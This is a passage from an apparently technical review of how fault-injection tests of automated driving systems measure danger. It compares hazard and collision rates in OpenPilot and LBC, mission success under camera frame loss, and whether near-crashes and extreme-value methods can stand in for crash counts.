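This test doesn't show whether the newer version resists side collisions, because Zhao and colleagues chose bits only by their effect on acceleration, and acceleration faults hadn't caused any side collisions in the older version either. The forward-collision rate can't be compared directly with the older version's 43.75% for acceleration faults, because the new test left out the stopped vehicle and the cut-in, where extra speed is especially dangerous. The result does show that a search can still find harmful bits after a major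 redesign, and that the vehicle can leave its lane in half the runs without a single side collision.

These rates come from a search for the worst faults, so they don't apply to random bit flips. They probably also overstate how often an ordinary lane departure ends in a collision, because the damaged weights that cause the hazard stay in memory.

### One hazard definition, two driving systems

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues flipped two bits of a single weight in OpenPilot, a driving system designed to be supervised by a driver, and in Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system designed to drive without a human. Both systems drove along a curved road in cloudy weather.

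Events were classed at three levels of severity. A lane invasion was any crossing of a lane marking. A hazard was either following a vehicle too closely while the gap was closing, or going a set distance out of the lane (0.1 m, for example) above a set speed. An accident was a collision. LBC had no vehicle ahead, so the lane hazard was the only hazard it could have.

| System and weights | Lane invasion | Hazard | Accident | Accidents per 100 runs with a hazard |
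|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, random | 6% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 100 |
| LBC, 50 most important | 14% | 14% | 14% | 100 |
| OpenPilot, random | 23.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 4 |
| OpenPilot, 50 most important | 62.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 2 |

Every hazard in LBC ended in an accident, but almost none in OpenPilot did. Schmedding and colleagues explain that LBC has no alerts or safety checks, while OpenPilot hands control back to the driver when its checks detect a problem, as it did in about a fifth of the runs with faults. OpenPilot's low accident rate therefore depends partly on a driver who is ready to take over, and a driverless car with the same hazard rate might crash far more often.

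The stricter hazard limit removed many false alarms. OpenPilot crossed a lane marking in 10% of its golden runs, but none of those runs had a hazard. With faults in the 50 most important weights, counting only hazards as alarms, rather than every lane invasion, cut the share of runs with an alarm from 62.5% to 22.7%. The vast majority of the remaining alarms were false.

Zhao and colleagues tested the same driver-assistance system, yet about nine in ten of their hazardous runs ended in a collision. They chose individual bits for their effect on the car's path, whereas Schmedding and colleagues chose only the weights that way. Zhao and colleagues also found that their faults could delay or suppress hazard warnings, which may account for part of the difference. The share of hazards that turn into collisions is therefore not fixed, even for one product.

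### What mission success leaves out

Yuan and Kurdahi reported mission success rather than hazards for FaultGene, their 2026 method for generating fault tests. In the hardware-in-the-loop reference tests, they removed camera frames from a driving system with separate perception, planning and control programs. The table shows the success rates.

| Scenario | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
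| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |

The percentages are consistent with 240 runs per cell. If so, failed overtaking manoeuvres rose from 7 to 109 as frame loss increased from 1% to 10%. The comparison starts at 1% frame loss, so it doesn't show how many of the 7 failures at that level would have happened without a fault.

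The success rate clearly falls as more frames are lost, but it doesn't show how dangerous the runs were. In the 131 successful runs with 10% frame loss, the car may have passed the other vehicle at 1.5 m every time, or at 0.2 m in half of them. In a failed run, the car may have crashed or stayed safely behind the other vehicle. If the gaps in the successful runs shrank steadily as more frames were lost, measuring them could show testers the growing danger before the success rate fell.

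The tests that FaultGene generated gave a similar pattern, with overtaking success falling from 94.83% to 62.33%. This supports using them to find sensitive manoeuvres, but doesn't show that they reproduce the same near misses. Publishing the clearances that Yuan and Kurdahi already use to screen these tests would help to show whether they do.

### Near misses and crashes among human drivers

Traffic researchers turned to near misses because crashes are too rare to study quickly. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) recorded everyday driving in instrumented cars for its 100-Car study and counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. Near-crashes can stand in for crashes if the two have similar causes and if places or behaviours with more near-crashes also have more crashes.

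Good evidence supports the second condition. *Evaluating relationship between near crashes and crashes* found a strong relationship in the 100-Car data between how often risk factors contributed to near-crashes and how often they contributed to crashes. But adding near-crashes to the crash data led to consistent underestimates of risk.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

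The link was much stronger in Virginia than in California, however. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Hard braking can therefore help to find dangerous roads, but a tester can't apply one state's conversion factor to the other. The braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, so the study can detect only dangers that persist.

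Critics dispute the first condition, that near misses and crashes have similar causes. Knipling (2015), in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argued that the near misses in such studies are unlike serious crashes and that researchers shouldn't use them to study most crash causes. Transport Topics (2015) reported that 43% of trucks' near misses and similar events would have been rear-end collisions if the truck hadn't avoided them, whereas rear-end collisions made up 12% of the crashes in a study of serious truck accidents. A count of near misses can therefore consist mostly of events in queues and slow traffic, with very few that resemble rarer and deadlier crashes.

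*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) partly answers this objection. It rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes by hand and compared them with crashes and normal driving. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling moderate- and high-severity events, but that the link to the most extreme crashes still needs work.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

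*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the ratio of crashes to near misses is unstable, so researchers developed an alternative to using a fixed ratio. It is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events more extreme than most or all of those observed. Researchers can use it to estimate how often a near miss would become a crash, based on how much rarer near misses become as their severity increases.

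Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied the method to simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. They took the smallest time to collision in each encounter and kept the encounters below a limit $\tau$, typically between 1 and 2 s. They then fitted a curve to these values. The chance that such an encounter reaches a time to collision of zero, which means a crash, is

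$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,\tau}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the values spread below the limit and $\xi$ describes the shape of the curve. If $\xi$ is negative, the curve has an end point. If it ends before reaching zero, the estimated chance of a crash is exactly zero.

The researchers simulated five separate hours of traffic at each junction, using a machine-learning model that had learned to imitate drivers from real traffic. When they fitted each hour on its own and averaged the results, the predicted crash rate fell within the 95% interval for the real rate at all five junctions. When they combined the five hours before fitting, the predicted rate fell within the interval at three junctions.

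This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. The junctions had between one and eight police-reported crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide. A prediction of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals, although choosing that number requires some knowledge of the real crash rates.

The combined data also show how much the crash estimate depends on the shape of the curve. At one junction, the fitted values were $\tau$ = 1.5 s, $\sigma$ = 0.42 and $\xi$ = −0.33. This curve ends at a time to collision of 0.23 s, so it gives crashes a probability of zero, but the junction had two in three years. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Simulating the Unseen* that the method relies on strong assumptions about extreme values, which are hard to check. They consider near-miss measures reliable for ranking situations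 by severity, but unreliable for estimating crash risk.

Liu and colleagues also tested SUMO's rule-based drivers at their default settings, and the crash predictions were zero or statistically invalid at every junction. They suspect the settings caused this, since earlier studies succeeded after adjusting similar drivers to match the junction. Counting simulated crashes directly worked even worse. At one junction, the machine-learned drivers crashed so often that this method predicted 47,304 crashes a year, when the actual figure was 2.67. Simulated collisions are therefore only an estimate of harm, and the estimate can be poor if the other drivers behave unrealistically.

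Many practical questions also remain open, including how to select the extreme events, how many to collect and which near-miss measure to use (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023, *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory*).

### Do these results apply to a faulty automated vehicle?

Near misses with human drivers usually end safely because somebody reacts. In the 100-Car data, the driver reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in just 5 of 14 crashes. Jonasson's extreme-value analysis of the same study, in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, also found a severe mismatch between near-crashes and crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle in front.

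Part of this difference comes from the definition of a near-crash. McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre. A driver who looks at a phone and happens to stop short of the car ahead without braking hard may not appear in the data.

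The ratio of about 11 near-crashes to each crash among human drivers doesn't apply to a car that has lost sight of a van. Like a driver who doesn't react, the car would avoid a collision only by luck or because somebody else braked. Applying the human ratio to STAFI's hazardous runs would predict about 30 collisions, but there were 342. The definitions differ, and STAFI searched for harmful faults, but the gap is large enough to show that applying a ratio from one setting to another can be badly misleading.

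Closest-approach distance avoids one of the problems with human data because a simulator records it whether or not anybody reacts. But extrapolating from it to collisions has another problem in fault-injection campaigns, which may mix runs that the fault affects with runs that it doesn't. Suppose a fault does nothing in 96% of runs and disables braking in the other 4%. The distances in the harmless runs come from a car with working brakes, so even a curve that fits them perfectly can't be used to predict collisions in the other 4%. Extrapolation is more likely to work if the tester applies it only to runs in which the fault changed the car's behaviour.

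Evidence from human drivers probably applies best to brief faults. If a wrong throttle command lasts a tenth of a second and the system then works normally, the car can still react to danger, much as an attentive driver would. But the driving system may react faster or slower than a person, so a 2 m gap may carry a different risk than it would with a human driving.

Researchers have begun to use data from automated vehicles themselves. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes extreme-value estimates of crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles based on automated vehicles' sensor data. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* estimated collisions with pedestrians from pedestrians' close encounters with Motional and Lyft test fleets. Both kinds of data come from ordinary driving without deliberate faults. FADE's physical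 tests involved faults but didn't examine whether near misses predict crashes.

### False alarms and missed hazards

An alarm can be right or wrong in two ways each, which gives four kinds of run:

| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | STAFI's right-steering faults: all 80 cars left the lane, and 70 then had a side collision. | STAFI's golden runs: 1% left the lane, and none had a collision. |
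| **No alarm** | One damaged LBC network: 84.7% of runs had an accident, but only 53.3% had a lane invasion. | Rubaiyat and colleagues' faults in the camera's distance estimate: none of 557 caused a hazard. |

In the LBC case, at least 31.4% of all runs ended in an accident without a recorded lane invasion. Schmedding and colleagues don't explain these runs. In another of their examples, the car took a left turn too wide and hit a wall. Lane markings are often missing inside intersections, so a tester who relied on them could miss such a crash.

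Closest-approach distance would also miss a collision with a wall unless the tester included walls and other fixed objects, and min-CIPO would miss it if the wall was never in the planned path. The simplest way to avoid missing such collisions is to log them directly.

False alarms are less serious than missed hazards in a single test, since somebody can review the run. They matter more when a tester compares two versions of a system. If version A has 20 alarms and 2 collisions, and version B has 10 alarms and 8 collisions, B looks safer by alarm count even though it is more dangerous. A stricter limit for raising an alarm may remove some false alarms, but it can also exclude the near misses that make the metric useful.

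Studies rarely publish the four counts together. Separate totals for hazards and accidents, like those for STAFI, show how common each was but not how many runs had both. If studies published each run's metric values and whether it had a collision, readers could count all four kinds of run.
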